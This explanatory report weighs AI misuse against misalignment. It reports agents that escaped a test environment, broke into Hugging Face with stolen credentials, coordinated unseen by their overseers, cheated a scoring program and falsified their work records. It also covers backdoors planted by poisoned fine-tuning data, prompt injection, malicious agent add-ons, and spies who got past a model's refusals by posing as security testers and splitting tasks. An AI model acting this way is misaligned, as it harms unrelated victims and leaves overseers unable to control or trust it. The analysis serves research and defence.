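This attack may not be easy for an outsider. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the training examples to cause the effect. An attacker who could add only a few documents to someone else's data would fall far short of that share. The method suits someone who controls the fine-tuning, such as a dishonest employee or a person who publishes altered versions of free models.

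The results are also hard to direct, because the bad behaviour is scattered across many topics and does not serve a particular goal. An attacker with a specific aim, such as theft, would gain more from a backdoor built for that purpose. The models in the experiment usually still refused openly harmful requests, so they would not have been especially useful to criminals. A developer would also probably notice if a fifth of a model's answers to ordinary questions were alarming.

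An attacker can make misalignment harder to detect by using a trigger. Betley and colleagues produced models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a certain word. Ordinary testing that didn't include the word would find little wrong.

Adding clean data can strengthen such a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model to reply only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and still used English for everyone else.

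Their explanation is that the lists for Michael always pair the name with the task of writing numbers. A model trained only on these lists tends to connect German with the task, so the name has no effect in an ordinary conversation. The ordinary lists involve the same task without the hidden influence of German, so the name becomes the best clue for when to use German.

The researchers also trained the model on examples of cheating on tests, each with an instruction to do whatever made the grading program accept the answer. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time when given the same instruction, roughly the same rate as before. When only 20% of the examples showed cheating and the rest were honest, the rate rose to 16%. The models were small and the rates modest, but a company that tested a suspicious file by training on it alone could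 wrongly conclude that the file was safe.

Reading the training data would not always reveal an attack. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers used a misaligned model to write number sequences and removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned. Clarke and colleagues note that this only works if both models started from the same original model, so an attacker would have to know which model the victim planned to train.

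These experiments show that a malicious person can create misalignment. A poisoned model can meet Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment even though an outside attacker wanted the harm, so the case can count as both misuse and misalignment. A free model that a criminal fine-tunes for personal use may do exactly what the criminal wants while being misaligned with the company that released it.

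A company could cause the same thing by accident if it fine-tunes a model on poor code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models learn the intended task before they become misaligned, so stopping training early can avoid the problem. Training GPT-4o in much smaller steps prevented about three-quarters of the misalignment with little loss of skill. Betley and colleagues had been more doubtful that stopping early would work. Even if it does, it helps only honest developers, because a criminal who wants a misaligned model can keep training it.

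### Which attacks have caused losses

Some attackers have used add-ons for AI agents as well as text planted on websites. Matsuoka reports that researchers examined 98,380 add-on skills for agents and confirmed that 157 were malicious. Some stole data and others took control of the agent. One person or group was behind just over half of the malicious skills, and the registries removed all 157. In another incident, users received an official extension for an AI agent that contained a destructive instruction, but the instruction failed to run.

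People have also uploaded about 100 harmful models to Hugging Face. The harm came from ordinary malware that runs when someone opens the file, not from anything the models had learned. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to early August 2026 and found no public case in which investigators confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model.

| Case | Who was behind it | What is confirmed | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
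| EchoLeak, 2025 | Security researchers | A working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot | None |
| Scam advertisement, 2025 | A scammer | Hidden instructions on a live page | None through a fooled AI reviewer |
| Promotional text for assistants' memories, 2026 | 31 companies | Real attempts, with varying success | None shown |
| Malicious text in Google's web search, 2025–26 | Mostly pranksters and experimenters | Instructions on live pages | None reported |
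| Payment fraud, 2026 | A fraudster | Live websites, and payments by four of 26 models in a test | None traced to an AI agent |
| Malicious skills, 2026 | Several attackers | 157 harmful add-ons in public registries | No count of victims |
| Poisoned training and emergent misalignment | Researchers | Laboratory results | None |

The clearest damage in Matsuoka's review came from AI agents that no outsider had attacked. In one case, Anthropic was testing a model that had internet access by mistake. The model's instructions mentioned a software package that did not exist, so it published a malicious package under that name, and 15 real computers ran it within about an hour.

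The lack of confirmed losses is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because victims may not notice a successful attack. The EchoLeak email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, and someone who follows a biased recommendation may never learn that a company planted it. Still, if criminals were making large sums this way, some victims would probably have noticed the missing money. Google suggests that attackers have held back partly because AI systems often couldn't carry out the harmful action reliably, even when they followed a planted instruction. It expects this to change as agents become more capable.

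## The view that defects hold malicious users back

If AI systems often fail to finish tasks for outside attackers, they should also fail malicious users, who operate the systems themselves. A malicious user usually needs the system to get many things right, whereas an attacker who registers a package name that a model invented needs the model to make that error for only one of what may be thousands of users. On this view, unreliability happens to protect against misuse, and developers weaken that protection whenever they make their systems more reliable.

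### Why long plans fail

Suppose a fraudster asks an AI agent to set up a fake online shop. The job takes 20 steps, such as registering a web address, writing the product pages and opening an account to receive payments, and the shop won't work unless every step succeeds. If each step has a probability *p* of succeeding, the probability that *n* steps all succeed is:

*pⁿ*

If each of the 20 steps has a 95% chance of success, the fraudster's chance of getting a working shop is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. By contrast, repeated tries raised the attacker's chance of success in the earlier calculation, because a single failure by the AI was enough.

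Now suppose the fraudster checks every step and has the agent retry each failed step once. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The chance that all 20 steps succeed rises to 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%. This takes little extra work, since on average the agent repeats only one of the 20 steps.

The fraudster may not notice every failure, however. The table gives the chance that all 20 steps succeed under different conditions.

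| Chance that one try succeeds | No retries | One retry, all failures noticed | One retry, half of failures noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% | 32% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 59% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | 90% |

A fraudster who checks all the work of a 95% reliable agent does better than one who trusts a 99% reliable agent completely. Unreliability therefore gives much less protection when the malicious user can recognise a failure.

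The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. If the failures all fell in the same few jobs, as many as 95% of jobs could succeed without retries. If each job had exactly one failure, none would.

The calculation also assumes that the plan has no way around a failed step, and that a second try is as likely to work as the first. The second assumption is wrong for stable errors, such as an invented package name that the model repeats every time. Finally, the calculation assumes that a failure wastes only a little time. Someone whose application for a payment account is rejected can apply again, but a burglar who sets off an alarm may not get another chance.

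### Spies who checked the AI's work

A 2025 spying campaign shows how skilled people cope with an unreliable system. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and banned the group's accounts as it found them over the next ten days.

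The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human operator took two to ten minutes to review its findings and approve the attack.

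Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check every result it claimed. Anthropic says this problem remains an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

The false claims must have slowed the group down, but they did not stop it. Many were easy to check, because the group could test a password by trying to log in with it. The group could also tolerate failing at most of its targets, unlike the fraudster who needs one particular shop to work. Anthropic does not say how long the checking took or whether false claims caused any of the failed break-ins, so we can't tell how much protection the false claims gave. The company could also see only the group's use of Claude, not the operators' other activity.

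Claude could also be deceived, and this defect helped the group. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the operators pretended to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Claude accepted the story, which let the campaign begin, although its unreliability then slowed the campaign down.

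### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Less skilled people may not notice when an AI system is wrong. Researchers have studied this in biology because governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Models already do very well on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

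*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the safety filters that normally screen requests, while the other could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked on tasks resembling steps in producing a virus.

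Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks and reached more of the intermediate stages. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

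Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Over the weeks, the group with AI became less convinced that AI was helping, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at the one task for which the researchers could test this.

The trial cannot rule out a substantial benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as an estimate of the most harm that the best models could do.

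### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Many people took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on practical skills that a chatbot can't teach. If so, better models might not help beginners much. But if the models' own errors held people back, the protection would disappear as the models improved.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) looked for an answer in the participants' chats and notebooks. Their analysis, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, covers a task that begins with a choice people can make entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original trial counted 56 as having requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. This seemed to show that beginners lacked practical skill.

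But the notebooks showed that many people had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 of the 60 made choices that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of those who had a workable plan. Bad advice was clearly part of the problem, but we can't assume that better advice would have brought everyone up to the same rate, because these 29 people may have been more able than the others.

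Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, which matters most for beginners. A trial with current models could therefore show a larger benefit.

AI already helps beginners more with work they can do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and computer tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a test that required long answers about virology, where people with AI scored 0.53 and those without it scored 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares this study with the laboratory trial and concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with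 physical work.

Most other trials have been small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials. One, with eight participants, found no evidence that AI helped. The other, with ten, found a trend suggesting that AI helped but was too small to be conclusive.

One of the newest trials, in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), had 20 participants. Ten used the company's Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to write a laboratory plan for recreating a virus that could serve as a weapon. Nobody did laboratory work, and the results were not statistically significant. Because both groups had AI, the trial could compare the two models but not measure how much either one helped. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

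Even the best current systems have trouble deciding what to do next in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects up to the moment when the scientists had to make a decision, then asked the agents to choose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The score may be a little harsh, because another choice might sometimes have been equally good.

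Reilly and colleagues also found that one-sentence hints could get the agents to use knowledge they had failed to apply. An expert is more likely than a beginner to know which hint to give. Such errors would therefore hinder the least skilled malicious users most and give little protection against a trained scientist.

### Giving wrong answers on purpose

Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, suggests using this weakness deliberately. It points out that users can easily recognise a refusal and look for a way around it. A plausible but incorrect answer to a dangerous question might deter them better.

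The 20-step calculation shows why this could work. A user always notices a refusal, and can then reword the question or try another model. But the user may not notice a false answer until the whole plan fails, and by then can't tell which step went wrong.

But a developer can't always tell a criminal from a scientist who studies vaccines. If the system mistook the scientist for a criminal and gave a false answer, it would ruin honest work and might cause an accident. An expert criminal could also check the answer against another source. And once people knew that a model sometimes lied on purpose, they would have reason to doubt its correct answers about anything that sounded dangerous. If the model refused instead, honest users would at least know to look elsewhere.

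### How reliable the best models have become

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably AI models do things that people find easy. The test, from November 2026, has 544 questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that got one right also got the others right.

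The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Each of the five could answer at least one question in every group, so they had the necessary abilities but didn't use them reliably.

If the steps of the fraudster's plan were independent and each as easy as one of these questions, a single-try accuracy of 96–98% would give the 20-step plan a 44–67% chance of success. Checking each step and retrying it once if it failed would raise that chance to 97–99%. Real steps may be much harder than counting mugs, so these figures are only illustrative.

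The questions are also harder for AI than typical easy questions. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues tried each of the original questions four times on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept only those that at least one model got wrong at least once. The high scores in November suggest that models have improved since then. Part of the apparent gain may be luck, though, because a model that gets a question wrong once in four tries will usually get it right the next time.

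Weaker models are far less consistent, and one of those in the test answered only 18.6% of the groups correctly every time. A criminal who loses access to the best models may therefore be left with much less reliable ones. Of the remaining errors, 73% involved pictures. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Someone who needs a model to judge a photograph of a machine or an experiment would probably still have to check its answers carefully.

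### Whether alignment makes misuse easier

A malicious user can also fail because the AI system is competent but pursues a goal other than the user's. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine what follows if developers solve this problem. They discuss future AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work, and call it aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want.

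They start from two dangers. Misaligned AI of this kind might take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. Aligned AI would do what the people in charge of it wanted, and those people might want to dominate everyone else. Friederich made the second argument in 2023, reasoning that a completely aligned system would by definition do whatever its operators wished.

A would-be dictator needs to be able to steer an AI system through every stage of a long plan. If the system abandoned the plan partway through to pursue its own goal, the dictator could not use it to hold on to power. It might still cause a catastrophe, but not the one the dictator wanted. Making the system follow instructions faithfully would remove this obstacle, so progress on alignment could increase the danger from misuse.

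Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept much of this argument but deny that society faces a strict dilemma, in which avoiding one danger always means accepting the other. One of their several reasons is that the result depends on whose goals the system follows. A system that served everyone whose interests matter morally would leave nobody for its operators to exploit. That answers the purely logical argument, although nobody has shown how to build such a system or how it should act when people want incompatible things.

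Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out a dictator's plan. The opposite is also possible, since a system that follows orders only some of the time could still do terrible damage on one occasion. Some misaligned systems may be less dangerous than others, for example if they have a limited goal they can complete and so have less use for unlimited power.

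### Goals that stay fixed and goals that follow their owner

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A system is statically aligned with a group if its goals match the group's current goals, and dynamically aligned if its goals continue to match the group's even when the group changes its mind.

Suppose a city installs an AI system to control its traffic lights, and the system and the city's officials share the goal of shortening journeys. Later, new officials want to use the lights to stop protesters from reaching the city hall. A dynamically aligned system would adopt the new goal and help them. A system with only static alignment would keep trying to shorten journeys, which would hinder the new officials.

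The static system would keep pursuing its original goal even if the officials had a good reason to change it. If they decided to accept slower traffic so that children could cross the road safely, the system would still keep the cars moving. Static alignment therefore makes lasting misuse harder but can turn into misalignment, while dynamic alignment keeps the system under its owners' control and leaves more room for misuse.

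The choice between the two depends partly on who the owners are and what limits they face. This is one reason Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say the tradeoff depends on context. They also think many social measures, such as reducing races between AI developers, could lower both risks.

### The tradeoff in current methods

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some common alignment methods probably make misuse easier. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models more helpful and accurate. Without this training, a model might be too erratic for anyone to use in a complicated crime. Developers also train models to avoid harm, but a user who gets around that training still has a helpful and accurate assistant.

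A malicious actor who can retrain a model can also use the same methods to replace its goals with harmful ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the developers of constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback from another model instead of people, admitted that their method could make harmful systems easier to train.

How much this matters depends on people's access to the model. Anyone who can chat with it can try to trick it, but retraining it requires more access. The company's designers have that access, and so does anyone who downloads a model with public weights. A government could also force designers to retrain a model for its own purposes.

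The argument is hard to test because it concerns systems that don't yet exist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion necessarily speculative, and they examine only a few methods. Today's evidence fits the idea that making an assistant more useful also makes it more useful to criminals. But it doesn't show that alignment training increases total harm, because the same training prevents accidents and leads models to refuse many harmful requests.

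### Whether robustness is an exception

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no equally direct route to catastrophic misuse from research on robustness, a system's ability to keep working properly when given unfamiliar or hostile inputs. This is because such research tries to make a system's behaviour more stable without choosing what that behaviour should be. If it succeeded, users could no longer trick a model into abandoning its goals.

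They do mention that robustness could indirectly make misalignment worse, because nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system if developers gave it bad goals.

The exemption is convincing for the kind of robustness that keeps a model refusing when someone tries to trick it, but less convincing for the kind that helps it perform tasks reliably in unfamiliar conditions. Research can improve both at once, making a model harder to trick but also more dependable for criminals. The spies in 2025 would have saved time if Claude had made fewer false claims while exploring unfamiliar computer networks. Raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99% would raise the fraudster's chance of completing all 20 steps from 36% to 82%.

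### Whether an aligned system would refuse

One reply to the whole argument is that a properly aligned system could decline harmful work. Google DeepMind defines alignment by the developer's intent, and under that definition alignment would then reduce misuse. The supposed tradeoff would come from defining alignment as obedience to the user.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept part of this reply. They would expect a system far more capable than people to resist misuse most of the time if it had a firm goal of doing so. But training might instil that goal only partly, leaving a system that follows instructions well but is poor at resisting misuse. An attacker could also have planted a backdoor during training without the system detecting it.

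Developers may not want such a system either. Customers may dislike an assistant that argues with them. Many safety researchers also want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it and change its goals. A system that accepts any correction would accept one from a criminal who gained control of it, but to resist all harmful changes, it would have to judge which changes are harmful, and its developers might be unable to overrule it if it judged wrongly.

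Claude's refusal training didn't prevent the spying campaign because the operators lied about who they were and what they were doing. Even a system with excellent values could help a criminal who deceived it, so to refuse reliably it also needs good information about its users and their plans.

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) doubts that current training gives models the right kind of goals. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. These norms can conflict, for example when a truthful and helpful answer would also be dangerous. Millière argues that many of the most effective tricks exploit such conflicts by presenting a request so that one norm seems to outweigh another.

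A person whose duties conflict can stop and think about which one matters more in the situation. Millière argues that language models lack a robust ability to do this. Training has taught them to react in certain ways to certain kinds of request, and these reactions can fail when a request looks different. Millière calls this shallow alignment and thinks the problem persists in models that reason at length before answering.

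If this is correct, current models come close to the combination that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear, because they are helpful enough for a malicious user to steer but don't resist misuse firmly enough. Their lack of steady principles is a defect that helps malicious users. But Millière's conclusion is based on models available by 2025, and later ones may handle such conflicts better. A model can also refuse most harmful requests without human-like moral reasoning, as long as its reactions cover the tricks people actually try.

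People fall for similar tricks. A caller might persuade a bank clerk that an emergency justifies breaking the rules, but would have to start again with the next clerk, who may be more suspicious. Wording that fools one copy of a model will often fool the others too, until the developer notices and changes the model.

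## Whether an investigator can tell an attack from misalignment

In the example of Maria's merger file, the cause of each leak was stated at the start. In real cases, investigators have to work out the cause from logs and files, and an AI system tricked by an attacker may leave much the same traces as one that went wrong by itself. The best-documented example is the July 2026 break-in at the AI hosting company Hugging Face.

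### An intruder without a known owner

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that, over a weekend, an intruder had got into part of its infrastructure, taken login credentials and reached some internal datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had reported the matter to law enforcement. Its later reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

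The company therefore knew in detail what the intruder had done, but not which model it used or who was running it. The company suggested that the model was either a commercial one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its rules or a freely available one with no restrictions. Both guesses assumed that a person wanted to break in.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran a freely available model on its own computers.

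The agents belonged to OpenAI, which did not know this either. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the company contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity in one of its own security tests, but they did not connect it to the break-in. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in.

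When OpenAI went public on 21 July, Hugging Face had known for at least four days that an AI agent was responsible, without knowing whose it was. Explaining the incident required both Hugging Face's record of the harm and OpenAI's record of the agents.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, which asks agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the most its models could do, it had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with dangerous hacking. It had meant the agents to work in an isolated environment without internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat.

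An internal research model carried out most of this activity. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. The public model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

The July agents were not the first to use other people's access keys when a task proved difficult. On 13 May, an agent that needed a missing file for a training task searched the Hugging Face website and tried to get the file with a key that a user had left exposed online. On 26 May, agents in another training task found six such keys and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July break-in.

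OpenAI let two METR researchers and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spend six days at the company studying the July agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote while they worked. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, which OpenAI had not allowed, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

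The investigators disagree about the motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agent was trying to cheat on the test and suspected the site held the solutions. OpenAI likewise writes that the agents wanted to find the solutions online. But METR thinks most of them wanted to learn how the automatic scoring program worked.

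In METR's explanation, the agents could already produce a correct answer to any task, because within hours they had worked out how the test generated its answers. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each answer. They wanted to fool that check, and may have broken into a company to do so. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched the check on.

In both accounts, the break-in was an attempt to cheat, so the disagreement hardly affects how to classify it. Still, investigators who had access to the agents' written reasoning disagreed about why the agents broke in. An investigator with only Hugging Face's log would have had much less evidence.

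### Missing safeguards or a misaligned system

On the day OpenAI went public, Fortune (2026) wrote about the risk of models "going rogue" and also reported that the company had tested them without their usual guardrails. The first point suggests that the cause of the break-in lies in the models, while the second suggests that people caused it by removing the guardrails.

OpenAI has some evidence that the missing safeguards mattered. After the break-in, it repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers' coding agents normally have. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its earlier level.

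Other human decisions contributed. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved, and some of them may be impossible. These tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so much of the cheating seems to have come from agents that could not succeed honestly. OpenAI found that it had rewarded similar cheating during training. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to agents that were exploring the company's internal network during the same test, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it.

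But the missing safeguards only partly explain what happened. Without them, the agents were willing to hack, which was the job OpenAI had given them. They were not supposed to hack a company unrelated to the test, and many knew it. One wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope" but continued, partly because other agents were doing the same, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI about the messages, and none did.

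OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and most took no part. Reduced safeguards were therefore not enough to produce the behaviour, although some agents may have stayed out only because they never found the messages.

The two explanations are compatible, because misalignment is what was wrong with the system and reduced safeguards are why nothing stopped it. The break-in might not have happened if either had been different. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions both, describing models "operating under reduced safeguards" whose actions were misaligned with their tasks.

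It is harder to say how much weight to give each, because only OpenAI has tested what the safeguards would have changed, and the METR inquiry did not cover them. OpenAI also has an interest in the answer, since customers will worry less if the product they use has protections that the test lacked.

### Applying the two questions

An investigator can ask the two questions from the opening section, who intended the harm and whether it depended on the system failing. As far as the inquiries show, nobody intended the harm to Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to attack software, but only inside the test. The harm did depend on a failure. The agents were very competent, but they did something their developer did not want, which is the pattern for misalignment.

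The behaviour also counts as misalignment under Google DeepMind's definition, because the agents' reasoning shows that many of them recognised the limits of their task. OpenAI calls it misaligned too. That label does not depend on what OpenAI's staff knew in June, so it does not establish whether they were negligent.

Between 16 and 20 July, however, Hugging Face could not have answered either question. A criminal gang that wanted the data could have run the same kind of agents and left the same log of 17,600 actions, but that would have been misuse. OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents like this soon, so the next victim to find such a log may well have been attacked by people.

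Even inside OpenAI, an attack and misalignment were hard to tell apart, because some agents acted on instructions from other agents. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. METR found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with that agent, sometimes through other agents. OpenAI lists these messages among the causes of the break-in.

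An investigator with the record of only one such agent would see it read a stranger's text and do what the text asked, as Maria's assistant did in the prompt injection example. But the messages here came from another copy of an OpenAI model, and many of the agents were already looking for a way to cheat when they found them. An investigator would have to read what each agent did before it found any messages to see whether it was already looking for a way to cheat.

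### Whether the records can be trusted

The agents also falsified the records of their own work to convince the scoring program that they had solved their tasks honestly. They developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. Greenblatt reports that more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the set, contained false results produced this way.

All the examples METR saw were small tests that a reader could easily spot. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have caused a delay, but the result came back at once. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scoring program, and METR saw no sign that they had managed to alter the original transcripts afterward. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two organizations are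 describing different records.

The METR inquiry had other limits. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the removals hid nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also admits that its concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

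When a person carries out a break-in, investigators can often collect evidence that the suspect does not control. In this case, OpenAI held nearly all the evidence about why the agents acted as they did. The Decoder reports that METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents after the break-in.

### When a planted document looks like a misaligned model

In the Hugging Face case, the victim suspected an attacker, but the cause turned out to be misalignment. An investigator can also mistake an attack for misalignment. Ahad and colleagues planted a document in a shared store, which led AI agents to put customers' identification numbers in board reports. They wanted to know whether an investigator would find the planted document.

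Ahad and colleagues describe a company whose staff notice the forbidden numbers, decide that the model has learned a bad habit, and retrain it. The numbers disappear, then return with the next set of reports. The staff retrain the model again, but the document is still in the store, so the agents keep reading and following it. The researchers call this error the Misattribution Gap. The company is invented, but they tested the idea on 64 cases in which they had caused the harm themselves.

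They used three existing methods in which an AI system reads the log of a failure and tries to identify the cause. The planted document caused every failure, and the table shows how often each method identified it.

| How the method reads the log | Blamed the document | Blamed the model | Called the cause ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| By repeatedly narrowing down the part to search | 0 | 64 | 0 |
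| Step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

Ahad and colleagues write in their summary that "the attribution system" identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases, but only one of their three methods did. Another was right half the time. The third gave ambiguous answers, which they count as wrong in every case, reasoning that a company would retrain its model anyway. A careful investigator might instead respond to an ambiguous answer by checking the document store.

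The document was to blame in all 64 cases, so the test also had no comparison cases in which the model really was misaligned. A method that ignored the log would have scored 100% by always blaming the document or zero by always blaming the model, and in neither case could it tell an attack from misalignment. We can't tell from this test whether the method that was wrong every time was misled by the evidence or simply tends to blame models.

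Ahad and colleagues report odds of about 5 in 10²² against a result this bad arising by chance. They get this figure from the methods' published accuracy on ordinary failures, 53.5%, which leaves a 46.5% chance of error in each case:

*0.465⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²²*

This treats the cases like 64 separate coin tosses. If the method has a fixed tendency to blame models, the cases are more like one toss counted 64 times, and the tiny number means little. The 53.5% is not a fair standard either, because researchers built these methods to find which agent in a group made an error and at what point, not to choose between a model and its documents.

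The experiment still shows that at least one published method can be wrong about this kind of attack every time. A company that relied on that method would retrain its model and leave the attacker's document in place.

### What the logs can't show

Ahad and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that the problem goes deeper than poor tools. Their theorem concerns a system with a planted document in its memory and the logs it produces over any number of sessions. It states that a misaligned system with a clean memory could have produced exactly the same logs. The proof goes roughly as follows:

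1. Take the logs of the system with the planted document.
2. Imagine a second system with a harmless document in its place, which the agents retrieve just as often.
3. Train the second system's agents to break the rule at the same rate as the first system's agents.
4. The safety filters accept both documents, and both systems produce the same outputs, so someone who examines only the model's behaviour sees no difference.

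The conclusion depends on what the investigator is allowed to examine. In the proof, the logs include the documents the agents retrieved, and the two systems retrieved different ones. The logs therefore look identical only to someone who doesn't read those documents, or who mistakes the planted one for a genuine policy. That mistake is realistic, because Ahad and colleagues wrote their documents to look genuine. But the agents usually named the planted document in their reasoning as the authority for their actions, so an investigator who read the reasoning would know which document to ask about.

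Testing should distinguish an attack from misalignment if the investigator gives the model an empty memory. A misaligned model should keep breaking the rule, while a model that was only following the planted document should stop. The theorem's further claim, that testing can't reveal the difference, is true only of tests that leave the document in place.

The theorem is better read as a warning against judging a system by its behaviour alone. If two causes would produce the same evidence, that evidence can't make either more likely. Suppose a company knows from experience that planted documents cause one in ten of its failures of this kind. After reading a log that fits both explanations equally well, it should still put the chance of planted documents at one in ten. It needs different evidence, such as a record of who added each document, which the tested system did not keep.

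### Removing a suspect and trying again

Ahad and colleagues propose an experiment that supplies such evidence. The investigator runs the task several times to confirm that the harm occurs, removes one document from the store, and reruns the task. If the harm stops, that document was the cause. If it continues, the investigator puts the document back and removes another, beginning with those the agents read most often. Maria's company could do the same with the notes in her assistant's memory, using a harmless file in place of the merger papers.

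They tested the method in 25 cases with a planted document. In one, the harm did not occur again, so there was nothing to explain. The method found the planted document in 21 of the other 24 (87.5%) and raised no false alarms in 14 cases without an attack. A tool that searched for suspicious wording found none of the documents.

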